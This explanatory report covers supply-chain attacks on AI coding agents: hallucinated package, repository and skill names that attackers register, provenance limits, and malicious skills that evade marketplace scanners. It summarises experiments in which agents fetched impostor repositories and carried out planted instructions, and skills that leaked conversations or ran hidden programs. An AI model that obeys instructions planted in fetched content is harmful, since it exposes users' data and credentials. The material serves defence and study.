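Once the assistant knows a package exists, it has to check whether it is the one the user needs. The best evidence is that the project's own website or repository names the package and the package's registry page links back to the project. The registry page's link proves nothing alone, because the publisher fills in that page and can link to anyone's repository. The project's own pages can also mislead, since Eriksen found official documentation that named an unregistered package. *Package Hallucination Attacks on Coding Agents through Prompt Injection in Rule Files* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) shows that planted project rule files can also steer a coding agent to a package the attacker has chosen.

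In early 2024 Bar Lanyado, of the security company Lasso, noticed that models kept recommending a Python package called `huggingface-cli`. The real tool was part of a package with a different name. Lanyado published an empty package under the invented name, and it drew more than 30,000 downloads in three months, according to Durnas in *What is Slopsquatting?*. Alibaba had copied the wrong command into the instructions for one of its public projects. The test was harmless, so it isn't evidence of an attack, but it shows that people follow such recommendations and that companies repeat them.

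The npm package `unused-imports` contained malware. Its name shortens that of `eslint-plugin-unused-imports`, a genuine tool for tidying code. The malicious package still had 233 downloads a week in early February, and npm has since blocked it. Durnas considers it a possible case of slopsquatting but says nobody can prove why the attacker chose the name. Some downloads may have come from old documentation or other packages that depended on it.

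The third case is `react-codeshift`, the npm package that Eriksen registered in January 2026. Eriksen traced the name to a single upload of 47 model-written skills in October 2025, where a model had apparently merged the names of two real packages, `jscodeshift` and `react-codemod`. The case shows that an invented name can spread through copied files and attract installations without any attacker, so whoever registers it later reaches users who are already trying to install it.

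Download counts are weaker evidence in these cases than they seem. Eriksen's package drew about 74 downloads on its first day and between one and four on each of the next five. According to Eriksen, a newly registered name normally draws 60 to 100 downloads on its first day from security scanners and services that copy the whole registry, and none after that. If so, only about 12 of the first 86 downloads came from anyone trying to use the package. Eriksen plausibly attributes those to agents, but downloads by people following the same instructions would look identical in the data. Automated builds can also install a package repeatedly, so even 30,000 genuine installations could come from far fewer people.

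A high download count doesn't make a package safe. OpenSourceMalware, a site that tracks malicious packages, describes one that had 168,000 downloads and was still on npm after people had reported it.

Durnas instead recommends checking who registered the package, when, and whether this fits the project it claims to belong to. That works well against a stranger who has registered an invented name, but it fails when an attacker takes over a real publisher's account. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) reconstructs 41 malicious releases that attackers published with stolen credentials between 2018 and 2026. The study could identify or infer the publishing account for 21 of the npm releases. In all 21, the account had published the same package before, so an alert for new publishers would have caught none of them.

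### Waiting before installing a new release

Many hijacked releases disappear quickly, so several tools now let users delay installing new releases. GitHub's update service Dependabot added such a setting in July 2025, according to *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (2026). Two programs that install npm packages also have one, according to Stéphane Robert, who checked the registry's dates. The pnpm installer has waited 24 hours by default since version 11 in April 2026. npm's own installer has offered a waiting period since February 2026 but leaves it off by default.

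The 41 malicious releases in Santos-Grueiro's sample stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours. Strictly waiting one day after a release before installing it would have kept out 36 of them, and waiting seven days would have kept out 40. This is strong evidence for waiting, but only as a defense against attackers who hijack existing packages, as they did in the sample. A popular package has many users who notice trouble, whereas a package under an invented name may have almost no users, and its owner can let it age before adding malware or promoting it.

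By default, pnpm 11 does not apply its waiting period strictly, and it accepts a release younger than 24 hours if no older one fits the request. A package newly registered under an invented name has no older release, so this default would let it through. If the user sets the waiting period explicitly, pnpm 11.1.3 and later enforce it without that exception.

Waiting also delays urgent security fixes. npm's changelog lists a setting that exempts chosen packages and a warning for when the waiting period blocks a fix. An assistant could likewise wait by default and make an exception only for a release that fixes a known vulnerability in a package the user already has.

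### Malware records

An assistant can look up a package in OSV, a public database of vulnerable and malicious packages. The lookup should include the version as well as the name, because a malicious release may come between two good ones. Looking up a package that no longer exists is also useful, because its record is a warning about a later package with the same name.

A record means that somebody reported the package, but its publisher wasn't necessarily a criminal. According to OpenSourceMalware, 25–41% of the malicious packages entering OSV between October 2024 and January 2025 came from security researchers hunting for rewards. An assistant should still refuse to install such packages, but it shouldn't tell the user that a record proves a criminal attack. The absence of a record is weak evidence that a new or obscure package is safe, because few people have examined it.

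### Provenance and the Mini Shai-Hulud attack

Provenance is evidence of who published a package and how they built it. On npm and PyPI, it is usually an attestation, a signed record of the source repository and the automated process that produced the release. Many legitimate packages have no provenance, so an assistant that rejected every package without it would reject much of the npm registry. In Santos-Grueiro's samples of npm packages with regular releases, 51% of popular packages and 26% of randomly chosen ones had signed provenance.

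The assistant should also check that the attestation names the repository of the project the user meant. An attacker can build malware from their own repository and obtain a valid attestation for it. Without access to the real project's repository, though, they normally cannot obtain an attestation that names it.

In May 2026, an attack called Mini Shai-Hulud got around that limit. Its first target was TanStack, a family of popular JavaScript libraries. According to OSV's *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026), the official advisory, the attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages in about six minutes. The attacker used the project's own trusted publisher, an arrangement that lets a project's automated build publish releases to npm without a maintainer's password.

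The attacker published the malware without stealing a maintainer's password. A proposed change from outside the project ran code with the project's privileges, and that code planted files in a storage area that the release process later reused. During the release, the planted code read a temporary identity token from the machine's memory and used it to publish the malware. The malware then stole passwords and keys from anyone who installed it, and looked for other packages the victim maintained so it could infect them too.

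SLSA (2026), the project that defines a widely used scale for build security, confirms that the attestations were cryptographically valid. They named the right repository and release process, so a check against the expected source would have passed. According to SLSA, npm's built-in provenance reaches Level 2 of the scale, rather than the Level 3 that several reports attributed to the packages. Unlike Level 2, Level 3 requires the build service to isolate builds from one another, and a service that met Level 3 would have blocked the planted files. The two builds behind the malicious releases had also ended in failure, but the standard verification tools do not check whether a build succeeded.

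The worm spread to more than 170 packages. On the first day it hit Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, though outside investigators found no evidence that anyone had tampered with the code the company delivers to users. SafeDep's *Mini Shai-Hulud Strikes Again* describes an attacker who exploited the same weakness after the incident, using another project's trusted publishing to release ten malicious versions in August 2026. Santos-Grueiro counts 119 malicious versions of 46 packages that attackers had published in this way.

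Provenance can show that a package came from a particular project's build system, but not that the system was free of intruders. The check is still worth making because, for an invented package name, the important question is usually whether the package came from that project's build system.

A related check looks for a sudden loss of provenance, which might mean that someone has published by hand with a stolen password. An optional setting in pnpm refuses any release with weaker evidence than an earlier one. It would have flagged 17 of Santos-Grueiro's 41 malicious releases, but the attackers could have avoided 15 of those flags by adding evidence. In a test in September 2026, it also blocked the latest version of 16 of the 1,000 most popular npm packages. A single security fix that a maintainer published by hand caused 14 of those 16 blocks. A loss of provenance is a reason to investigate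 a release, but it is not enough to call the release malicious.

### Scripts, pinned versions and isolation

Some packages run a script during installation. This has legitimate uses, such as compiling code for the user's computer, but it also lets malware act before the user runs the program. GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026) announced that npm 12 no longer runs these scripts unless the user allows them. By default, it also blocks packages that come directly from a Git repository or a web address instead of the registry.

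The last two restrictions close a gap that GitHub (2026) had warned about in February, which let packages from Git repositories run code during installation even with scripts turned off. The TanStack malware started through such a package. npm 12's defaults would probably have blocked it, but they arrived two months later. Python has a similar risk, because pip may run a package's build code when it installs from source. Blocking installation scripts does not stop malicious code that runs when the user's program loads the package.

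An assistant should also give the exact version it checked. If it checks one release but prints a command without a version number, the user may install a newer release that nobody has checked. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes how SafeDep demonstrated this in January 2026 with a script that requested a package without fixing the version. The script looked harmless to a reviewer but became dangerous when a malicious version of the package appeared later. Pinning the version prevents this. A lockfile, which records the exact version of every package a project uses, does the same for the packages that those packages depend on. Neither helps if the pinned version was malicious from the start.

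For agents that must install packages without asking, TrendAI recommends a disposable container or virtual machine that starts from a clean image, allows connections only to approved addresses, logs every command, and resets after each run. The container should also hold no passwords or publishing tokens, because the TanStack malware spread by publishing to npm, which would probably be on the list of approved addresses.

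### One invented name, from lookup to decision

The Python package that the model invented for the hobbyist's electricity meter is written here as `{brand}-reader`, with a placeholder in curly brackets for the brand so that the printed name can't be registered. Suppose an attacker registered the actual name three weeks ago.

The existence check succeeds. A month earlier, the same PyPI lookup would have returned an error, and the assistant would have dropped the name. The package's page also describes it as a tool for reading data from that brand of meter, which matches the request. But the manufacturer's documentation doesn't mention a Python package, so nothing outside the package's own page confirms that it is the right one.

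The package is suspiciously new for a meter that has been on sale for six years, though it is old enough to pass a seven-day waiting period. Its publisher has no other packages and no visible connection to the manufacturer. The registry page links to the manufacturer's repository, but that repository does not mention the package. OSV has no record of it, which is little evidence of safety because hardly anyone has used the package.

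The package has a valid attestation, so an assistant that checked only for a valid signature would approve it. But the attestation names a repository in the publisher's personal account, not the manufacturer's. The release also comes only as source code, so installing it could run the publisher's build code. The assistant can download and read the files without installing anything, but finding no malware would not show that the package is safe.

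The assistant should neither recommend nor install this package, because every claim linking it to the meter comes from the publisher. It also shouldn't call the package malicious, since it has found no malware and the publisher could be an honest hobbyist. If the manufacturer's documentation named the package and the attestation matched the manufacturer's repository, the package being only three weeks old would matter much less, and the assistant could recommend the exact version it had checked. For now, it can write the code with an established package for the meter's type of connection, after putting that package through the same checks.

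## Finding the right repository or skill from a name

A developer who tells an agent to "clone" a project (download a copy of its repository) usually leaves the agent to fill in the owner's name. For example, a well-known series of JavaScript books is at `getify/You-Dont-Know-JS`. Someone who wants the books may know the title but has little reason to remember the owner's name, "getify".

Skills raise a similar problem, because users ask for a skill by its title but the marketplace lists it under an identifier that can look quite different. In both cases the user names something real, and the assistant introduces the error when turning the name into an address.

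In a July 2026 study of both cases, Spira and colleagues call the attack that exploits such errors HalluSquatting. The attacker works out which owner names or skill identifiers models tend to produce for popular projects, then registers them.

### Wrong owners for new projects

The researchers asked six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to print the command for cloning a named project, without using search or any other tool. Ten of the projects dated from 2025 and were trending on GitHub. The other five dated from 2013 to 2018 and each had more than 180,000 stars, GitHub's version of bookmarks. Each model answered 100 times per project, for a total of 9,000 answers.

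The models named the wrong owner in 92.4% of answers about the recent projects and 0.9% of answers about the old ones. In 53 of the 60 pairings of a model with a recent project, none of the 100 answers was right. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model on recent projects, was still wrong 72.3% of the time. SecurityWeek's *‘HalluSquatting’ Turns AI Hallucinations Into Botnet Delivery Mechanism* gives a rate of up to 85% for cloning, which comes from the paper's abstract, but the average in the full results is higher.

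The researchers attribute the gap to the training cutoff, the date at which a model's training data ends. A model can't have read about a project created after that date. This is an inference, and the old projects' popularity could also explain the gap. They had between 184,000 and 343,000 stars, while the recent ones had at most about 51,000, so the models had probably read far more about the old ones.

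Results for two projects from early 2025 favour the cutoff explanation. Claude Opus 4.5 named the right owner of both every time, and GPT-5.2 was right about one 98% of the time. The other four models were always wrong about both. Neither project had more than 29,000 stars, yet all six models were always wrong about the most-starred recent project, which appeared later in the year.

If the cutoff explanation is right, newer models will know most of these ten projects and fail on later ones. A tester should therefore choose projects created after the model's cutoff. Users are also likely to be hearing about those projects for the first time.

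### Why models agree on the same wrong owner

A model that lacks the owner's name still has to write something before the slash. All six models sometimes repeated the project's name there, which is a reasonable guess because many genuine projects have an account named after them. The two names matched in 46–47% of the addresses from the GPT models, 15–38% from the Gemini models and 10–16% from the Claude models. The models also credited projects to real but unrelated accounts, including those of large technology companies, and occasionally wrote a placeholder such as "username".

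Many of these errors are of little use to an attacker. If the model credits a project to a large company, an outsider can't publish under that company's account, so the command will usually fail. But in 27% of the 6,000 answers about recent projects, the model named a GitHub account that did not exist and that anyone could have registered. That share measures the danger better than 92.4% does, and it ranged from 2.8% to 58% depending on the project.

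An attacker also needs the model to give the same address repeatedly. In 26 of the 60 pairings, a single address made up more than half of the answers, and in 12 at least 90%. For three of the ten projects, one unregistered owner name made up about a third of all answers, averaged over the six models. An attacker can predict a repeated project name without querying any model. GitHub could predict it just as easily, which matters for the remedies below.

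### What searching first achieves

Many coding agents can search the web before they clone a repository. To see how much this helps, the researchers sent 1,500 requests to Cursor CLI, a coding agent that runs in a terminal. They used five recent projects, three models and up to nine ways of wording the request. The agent gave a usable address in 1,381 runs. The address was correct in 877 of the 939 runs where the agent searched (93.4%) and in 4 of the 442 where it didn't (0.9%).

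Overall, 500 of the 1,381 addresses (36%) were wrong. The agent skipped the search in 32% of the runs, and those runs produced 438 of the 500 errors. If the agent had searched in those runs too, and had made errors at the same rate as in the others, there would have been about 91 errors (6.6%).

That estimate could be too optimistic, because the model decided whether to search and might have done so more often when the answer was easy to find. The wording of the request gives better evidence, since the researchers chose it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never searched and was always wrong when told to "clone" one project, but it always searched and was always right when asked what the project's clone command was. The model, product and project were the same in both cases, so the search is the most likely reason for the difference.

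The same wording could have opposite effects on different models, as these averages over the five projects show.

| Request | Gemini 3 Flash searched, % | Gemini 3 Flash wrong, % | Claude Sonnet 4.5 searched, % | Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrong, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "clone X" | 99 | 12 | 21 | 79 |
| "I need to clone X" | 95 | 13 | 53 | 49 |
| "print a shell command to clone X" | 2 | 98 | 49 | 50 |

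GPT-5.2 behaved much like Gemini. Gemini 3 Flash would seem fairly safe in this product if tested only with "clone X", but almost always wrong if tested only with the last wording.

The product matters as much as the model. When asked to "clone X" for all ten recent projects, Cursor CLI searched in 59–99% of runs with four of its six models, and 1.5–8% of their addresses were wrong. Claude Opus 4.5 searched in 73% of runs and gave no wrong addresses in the 155 runs where it produced an address. Claude Sonnet 4.5 searched in 31%, and 71.5% of its addresses were wrong. Google's Gemini CLI, running Gemini 2.5 Flash, searched in about 15% of 500 runs. It found the right repository in 53 runs, all of which included a search. In 130 runs, it named an owner that anyone could register.

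Updating an assistant's software can also change its error rate. The researchers compared the January and April 2026 versions of Cursor CLI on one project, using the same model. The January version rarely searched and named the wrong owner in 13 to 15 of every 20 runs. The April version nearly always searched when told to "clone" the project, and its error rate for that request fell to 5.6%. When told to print the command instead, it searched in only 10% of runs and was wrong in 90%.

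### When several projects share a name

Searching did not solve the problem for one of the five projects, because other repositories had the same name. Gemini 3 Flash searched every time it was told to clone this project and still chose the wrong repository in 55% of runs. When the researchers asked for the clone command as a question, all three models were wrong about half the time. Judging by the published rates, this project probably accounts for most of the 62 errors that followed a search.

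Some of the results counted as errors may be what another user wanted. The researchers had one particular project in mind, but "clone X" could refer to any project named X. The assistant can settle which one the user means by asking, but not by searching more.

An attacker can also create a shared name by publishing a repository with the same name as the real project, and a search may then return both. The contents won't necessarily reveal the fake, because the attacker can copy the whole project. The researchers did this themselves in a later experiment, so that anyone who downloaded their repository by accident would get working software. They had not yet registered any false repositories when they measured the 93.4% success rate, so a search normally returned the real project without a fake alongside it. The success rate of search against a planted copy is therefore still unknown, and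 it could be well below 93.4%.

### Skills with two names

ClawHub, the marketplace for the OpenClaw family of personal assistants, gives each skill a title for people to read and a short identifier for software to use. The two often differ. The skill titled "DuckDuckGo Web Search", for instance, has the identifier `ddg-web-search`. When a user asks for a skill by its title, the assistant has to work out the identifier.

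The researchers asked OpenClaw, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, to install 14 skills by title, ten times each. In 127 of the 140 runs, it chose an unregistered identifier that an outsider could have claimed. In the other 13, it found the right skill. The researchers chose these skills because their names looked easy to get wrong, so the 91% error rate is a poor estimate for the average skill on ClawHub. But the problem also affects popular skills. In 40 attempts across four models, OpenClaw never managed to install the second most downloaded skill on the marketplace, which had 212,000 installations. It chose the same unregistered identifier in 38 of those attempts.

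The errors with skills had a different cause from those with repositories. In seven of the 14 skills, the assistant tended to drop a word from the title, often "skill". The assistant reads a file of installation instructions from ClawHub with each request, and that file uses the word "skill" constantly. The researchers suspected that models treated the word as filler. They gave the file to six chat models and asked which command an assistant should run for the popular skill. The models dropped the word in 48 of 60 answers. After the researchers rewrote the file without the word, the count fell to 17. Ten of those came from Claude Opus 4.6, whose answers did not change. A marketplace's own documentation can therefore cause these errors, and editing it can prevent many of them.

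Removing the file altogether did not help much. The models stopped dropping the word but mostly suggested other wrong ways to install the skill, such as commands for unrelated package registries.

ClawHub's search made matters worse for three of the skills, whose documentation was in Chinese. The request was in English, and the correct skill did not appear in the first ten results. The top result in each case was the copy that the researchers had registered under the English title, with a score more than twice that of the next skill. An assistant that installed the top search result would have installed the researchers' copy.

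### From a wrong address to planted instructions

To test what happens after a wrong guess, the researchers registered the owner name that models most often invented for one trending project. They then asked six coding products to clone the project, 20 times for each set-up. Some products read the downloaded files and acted on them immediately, while others did so only after the user asked an ordinary follow-up question, such as how to run the project.

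| Product | Model | Fetched the false repository, of 20 runs | Also carried out planted instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7 | 5 |
| Cursor | GPT-5.2 Codex | 7 | 4 |
| Cursor CLI | Grok Code | 17 | 6 |
| Gemini CLI 0.24.5 | Gemini 2.5 | 10 | 4 |
| Gemini CLI 0.25.0 | Gemini 2.5 | 10 | 7 |
| Windsurf | SWE-1.5 | 20 | 13 |
| Copilot Chat | GPT-4.1 | 7 | 7 |
| Cline | KAT-Coder-Pro V1 | 11 | 9 |

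The planted instructions varied across rows, so the last column is a poor basis for ranking the products. In total, the agents fetched the false repository in 89 of 160 runs and followed its instructions in 55 of those 89. An agent can't be relied on to notice that it has downloaded the wrong repository, so it is better to stop the attack before the download.

For skills, the researchers tested installation and use separately. OpenClaw and two related assistants, ZeroClaw and NanoClaw, installed a harmless false skill in 10 of 10 runs, except for OpenClaw with Claude Opus 4.6, which installed it in 8. The researchers then put a harmful version on their own machine and asked the assistants to use it. The assistants leaked the user's conversation in every run. They also ran a hidden program in every run, except for OpenClaw with GPT-5.4, which inspected the skill's files first and ran the program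 in 4 of 10. Multiplying the installation and use rates gives an estimate of how often the full attack would succeed, but no single run included both steps.

### Making the search compulsory

The remedy with the best evidence is to require a search before every fetch. Spira and colleagues suggest that builders show the model example plans that begin with a search, watch for words such as "clone" and "install" in the request, or change the fetching tool so that it runs only after the agent has searched. Changing the tool is the most dependable option because it blocks the fetch even if the model skips the search.

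A rule inside the fetching tool doesn't apply when a user asks the assistant to print a command, because the assistant fetches nothing. With that wording, Gemini 3 Flash was wrong 98% of the time. A builder therefore also needs to check the addresses in the assistant's written answers before the user sees them.

The kind of search also matters. *Skills That Don't Exist* tested 12 set-ups by asking them to name a suitable skill for a need the user described. Most of the set-ups could search the web, and their instructions told them to verify names. Even so, between 6.5% and 62.0% of the distinct names they produced were not in any skill registry or public GitHub repository. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 with search, the share was 49.4%. A web search for a phrase like "text editor tool" returns plenty of pages, but they don't show that anyone has published a skill under that name. When asked whether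 a name was real, the models did no better than chance.

Looking names up in a list of real skills worked much better at keeping invented names out. The researchers gave four open models the ten closest matches from such a list and told them to choose only from those. The share of invented names fell from an average of 40.8% to 3.2%. But the models rarely chose the right skill. The best model did so for 16.0% of requests, although every request had a correct answer, and two of the four did worse than they had without the list. Users who already know the name they want should fare better, because the assistant can look for that exact name.

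To find the right repository, an assistant can search the host for every project with the requested name, then look for the same kind of outside evidence as for a package, such as a link from the project's official website.

Requiring a web search causes a short delay for honest users and may cause problems with private repositories, which a public search cannot find. If an employee asks for an internal project, the search could return a public project with the same name, and the agent might clone that one instead. The agent should look first in the accounts and folders the user has already given it access to.

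### Asking the user

An assistant can also ask which project the user means. In the skill experiments, the researchers never saw an assistant list the matching skills and let the user choose. They doubt that human approval is a practical defence in general, because people are giving agents increasing freedom to act alone.

That objection is strong against asking every time, because users who must confirm every download will soon approve without reading, as Eriksen admitted to doing with an install prompt. It is weaker if the assistant asks only when several plausible projects share a name, which happened with one of the five projects in the search experiment. An owner's name alone won't help users who left it out because they didn't know it, so the question should include details they can recognise, such as what each project does, when it began and whether an official site links to it. An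 agent working overnight with nobody to ask can skip the download and report why.

### Reserving names and making them unique

GitHub or ClawHub could reserve the names that models are likely to get wrong, or redirect them to the real project. This would protect people whose assistants never search. It works best where models often give the same wrong name, as with the projects for which one invented owner made up a third of all answers. But new projects trend every day, and each would need its own reservations. Reserving an owner name would also block any honest person or company that might want it for an account.

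The list of skill names that assistants are likely to invent is very long. The 12 set-ups in *Skills That Don't Exist* produced 5,669 distinct invented names, and 92.8% of those names appeared in only one set-up. In a smaller experiment that repeated the same requests, the 500 most common names accounted for 57% of the invented recommendations. Reserving those 500 names would have left 43% uncovered, even if the marketplace had known in advance which ones to choose.

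ClawHub already has a procedure that could be used for this. OpenClaw's *Org and Namespace Claims* lets people ask staff to reserve, transfer or redirect a name that seems to belong to a real project or organisation. The procedure relies on somebody noticing the problem and filing a claim, so it suits well-known brands better than thousands of small projects.

Spira and colleagues also suggest that platforms could forbid two owners from using the same project name. This would stop an attacker from publishing a copy of a known project under an invented owner. But the rule looks very disruptive for honest users, because developers on GitHub routinely make their own copies of a project under its original name to propose changes, and thousands of them use the same plain names for personal settings or course exercises. Attackers could also still register invented project names, as they can on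 PyPI, where names are already unique.

### Changes to ClawHub

ClawHub has since moved away from unique identifiers. In May 2026, OpenClaw's documentation told users to install a skill by its identifier alone. The current instructions, in OpenClaw's *Skills CLI*, put the publisher's name before the identifier, and OpenClaw's *HTTP API* states that different publishers may use the same identifier. ClawHub told the researchers in May that it was considering stricter lookups and reserved names, but it's unclear whether their study prompted this change.

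Requiring the publisher's name should make the attack in the skill experiments harder, because an attacker can't capture a request just by registering an unclaimed identifier. But a user who asks for "DuckDuckGo Web Search" doesn't know the publisher, so the assistant must find or guess it, which is the same problem coding agents have with GitHub.

ClawHub's exact search mode returns only skills with the requested identifier, so an assistant can discover that its guess matches nothing. The default mode ranks skills by relevance. According to OpenClaw, a skill whose title or identifier precisely matches the search can outrank a far more popular skill that matches less closely. This helps users find small, well-named skills, but it also helps an attacker who copies a popular skill's title. Before accepting the first result, a builder should compare its publisher with the one named on the real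 project's own pages.

OpenClaw's installer also checks most community skills before downloading them and refuses any that ClawHub has marked as malicious or blocked. When ClawHub has confirmed the exact source code behind a skill, OpenClaw's `verify` command can report it, separately from any source link that the publisher merely declared. An assistant can then compare that source with the repository of the project the user had in mind. A skill that passes the malware check can still be the wrong one, and its publisher can change it later.

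Nobody seems to have repeated the skill experiments since the publisher's name became part of the install command, or the repository experiments on later versions of the coding products. Until someone does, a builder can run a small version with little effort by choosing ten projects created after the model's training cutoff, asking the assistant for each one in several wordings, and recording which owner it names and whether it searched.

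## Vetting tools, skills and documentation that an agent loads

A skill that an agent loads can be harmful even if it is exactly the one the user asked for. The publisher may have written it to steal passwords, or may have published a harmless version and changed it after people installed it. Tool servers and online documentation carry the same risk. A builder has to check what each item does, as well as whether it is the right one, and check again when it changes.

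### How a skill or tool server reaches the model

A skill is a folder containing an instruction file, `SKILL.md`, and sometimes scripts and other documents. The agent usually shows the model a short description of each installed skill. When a request seems to match, the model reads the full instructions, and it opens the other documents only if it needs them. This saves space in the prompt, but a reviewer who reads only the main file may miss instructions that the agent will later follow. According to The Hacker News (2026), agents give a skill roughly the same authority as a user's own prompt.

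When an assistant connects to a tool server through MCP, the server supplies a list of tools and their descriptions, which the assistant's software adds to the prompt. The model chooses a tool and writes a request, and the software sends it to the server and adds the reply to the prompt. The server's operator therefore controls the descriptions and replies that the model reads, and receives any data the model includes in a request. Many servers run on the operator's computers, where users can't inspect the code.

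Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, points out that a skill inherits the agent's permissions, so a malicious one can act through accounts the agent is already logged in to without exploiting a software flaw. A tool server on the user's computer typically has the same access as the account that started it. A remote server can access only what the assistant sends it and any accounts the user has connected to it.

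### Four moments to check

| Moment | Possible check | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | The marketplace scans the submitted files | The publisher later edits the files |
| Installation | The user or their company reads the exact copy to be installed | An update replaces that copy |
| Update | Someone compares the new version with the old one | A web page that the skill relies on changes without an update |
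| Each use | The agent's software blocks unexpected files and addresses | The skill misuses access that it needs, or gives bad advice |

A check at publication offers less protection when the marketplace doesn't host the files. Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Context Matters*, collected 238,180 skills from GitHub and three marketplaces. ClawHub hosts its skills, but Skills.sh and SkillsDirectory link to outside repositories, which the owners can edit at any time. The researchers also found seven abandoned repositories that an outsider could take over, so a skill can become harmful even if its author was honest. Marketplaces listed 121 skills from those repositories, one with more than 1,000 installations.

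Orca Security tested a prominent skill marketplace, which it does not name. The marketplace scanned each skill when it was first listed and again only when it became popular, and the skill's page showed the old result in between. The update command replaced all installed skills at once, and users could not review the changes or stay on a fixed version. Orca altered its own test skill after the first scan, and the altered version ran on real users' computers, though it reported only each machine's name and network address.

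### Skills that changed after people installed them

Zenity Labs documented a real attack of this kind. On 2 July 2026 an attacker copied the entire repository of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, into an account with a similar name. The copy included Paperclip's genuine skills. By 5 July these copied skills were gaining installations on Skills.sh and were still harmless. On 11 July the attacker added a setup guide that directed agents to download and run a program that steals passwords and keys. The skills remained available until 2 August.

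By then, the marketplace had counted more than 1.7 million installations of this family of skills. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* puts that figure in its headline, although the article explains that it does not count unique users. The number of people affected is probably far lower. On 11 July the leading skill had 7,800 recent installations and all six together had 46,600, so the six counts must have been almost equal. This suggests that most people installed the whole set and were each counted six times. If this pattern continued, 1.7 million would represent about 280,000 installations of the set.

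Even that number would include repeated installations by the same people and by automated systems. The attacker may also have inflated the counters, as Orca did on the marketplace it tested. Some people installed the skills while the skills were still harmless. The setup guide mattered only if an agent needed to install or start Paperclip. Zenity Labs does not know how many people lost data.

The same attacker published two Python packages on PyPI that contained a similar password stealer. Defenders spotted one in under two hours and the other in under an hour, while the altered skills lasted 22 days. One attacker is a small sample, but the difference is plausible because security companies have watched PyPI for years and skill marketplaces are new.

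The security company AIR demonstrated a change that would be harder to notice. According to The Hacker News, AIR made a skill for designing web pages with a Google tool and got it accepted into a collection that had about 36,000 stars on GitHub. It then advertised the skill on Instagram to marketers, salespeople and designers. The skill sent agents to a setup page on a domain that AIR controlled. At first the page led to Google's real documentation, but once many people had installed the skill, AIR changed the page to tell agents to download and run a script. The script only sent AIR the user's email address.

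AIR says it reached about 26,000 agents this way. Nobody has confirmed the figure, and AIR was launching a marketplace of vetted skills at the time, so it had a reason to make the danger look large. The method matters more than the number because the skill's own files never changed, so a user who compared each new version with the last would have found nothing. In the Paperclip attack, the same comparison would have revealed a new setup guide in seven places.

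### What marketplace scanners caught and missed

Attackers began publishing malicious skills on ClawHub early on. OpenSourceMalware counted 28 between 27 and 29 January 2026, and another 386 by 2 February. The skills were disguised as cryptocurrency trading tools and stole passwords and wallet keys. Koi, another security company, found 341 malicious skills among the 2,857 then on ClawHub (12%). By 16 February it had found 824 among more than 10,700 (just under 8%).

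ClawHub responded by adding automatic scans. One, from VirusTotal (2026), uses a language model to summarise what a skill's instructions and scripts would do. Another, ClawHub's own ClawScan, does not run the skill, according to ClawHub (2026). ClawHub has since removed the skills from the early attacks or marked them as malicious.

Between February and May, Unit 42 found five malicious skills that ClawHub had not blocked. Two installed password stealers on Macs. A third was still available in mid-May, although another company had publicly reported it in March. The last two made money for their publishers in ways that a malware scan could easily miss. One gave financial advice with links that earned its publisher a commission. It fetched a new product list at each use, so the publisher could change the advice at any time. The other had agents pool cryptocurrency in a scheme that favoured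 its operator. ClawHub deleted all five after Unit 42 reported them.

In June 2026, the security company Trail of Bits reported in *The sorry state of skill distribution* that it had gotten deliberately malicious skills past ClawHub's checks, a scanner from Cisco, and all three scanners used by Skills.sh. It built three of its four test skills in under an hour. Cisco's scanner flagged a dangerous setting in one of them, but rated the problem as minor and classified the skill as safe. An attacker can keep revising a skill until a scanner passes it, so a scanner's good record against known malware is weak evidence that it will catch skills designed to evade it.

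Scanners also flag many harmless skills. Holzbauer and colleagues report that the marketplaces' scanners flagged 46.8% of skills on ClawHub, 23% on Skills.sh and 6% on SkillsDirectory. They checked 2,887 flagged cases to see whether each skill fitted the project around it and how well established that project was. Only 15 (0.52%) still looked suspicious. This is good evidence of many false alarms, but it doesn't prove that the other 2,872 were safe. For example, the Paperclip copies would have fitted the project around them very well because the attacker had copied the whole project, and only the newness of the account would have counted against them.

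Legitimate skills can also look dangerous. Trail of Bits found a script in Anthropic's official skills for office documents that used a technique common in malware, most likely as a way around a restriction in Anthropic's hosting. A scanner can hardly tell such a script from an attack without relying on the publisher's explanation, and an attacker can write one too.

The share of malicious skills seems to be falling even as their number grows. A scan reported by Paubox labelled about 600 of 60,000 skills malicious in March 2026 (about 1%) and more than 3,000 of nearly 900,000 in May (about 0.3%). These labels also depend on a scanner, so they are only a rough guide.

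A builder can reasonably let a scanner reject skills but should not let it approve them. A "malicious" verdict is enough to block a skill, a milder warning should prompt a person to review it, and a skill that passes should go on to the other checks. Holzbauer and colleagues found scripts in only 12–16% of skills outside ClawHub, against 44% on ClawHub, so a tool that examines only code has nothing to examine in most skills. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) also warns that conventional malware scanners often miss attacks written as instructions to the model.

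Running a skill can reveal harmful behavior that is hard to spot by reading it. Zenity (2026), the company behind Zenity Labs, offers a free service that runs a skill with a live agent in a sealed environment, leaves fake passwords and files as bait, and records what happens. Zenity's research also found another malicious skill, which had more than 250,000 installations and had gone unnoticed for months. But a trial run shows only what the skill did at the time, so AIR's skill would probably have passed before AIR changed the setup page.

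Fake tool servers spread through similar channels. Island's *AgentBaiting* (2026) describes more than 800 malicious GitHub repositories that posed as skills or MCP servers, in a wave that peaked in April. They appeared more than 600 times in public registries and catalogues. Island's figure of 14 million downloads covers a wider operation of about 7,600 repositories, most of them unrelated to AI tools. The Cloud Security Alliance warns that registries copy skills from one another and lose security information in the process, so several listings for the same tool are not independent evidence that it is safe.

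### Documentation that names unclaimed packages

Agents also take instructions from ordinary documentation, including `llms.txt` files, which websites now publish for them. The format dates to a September 2024 proposal by Jeremy Howard of Answer.AI, according to rud.is (2026). A site's `llms.txt` lists its important pages with short descriptions, and `llms-full.txt` contains their full text. A coding agent can look in these files for the command that installs a company's software.

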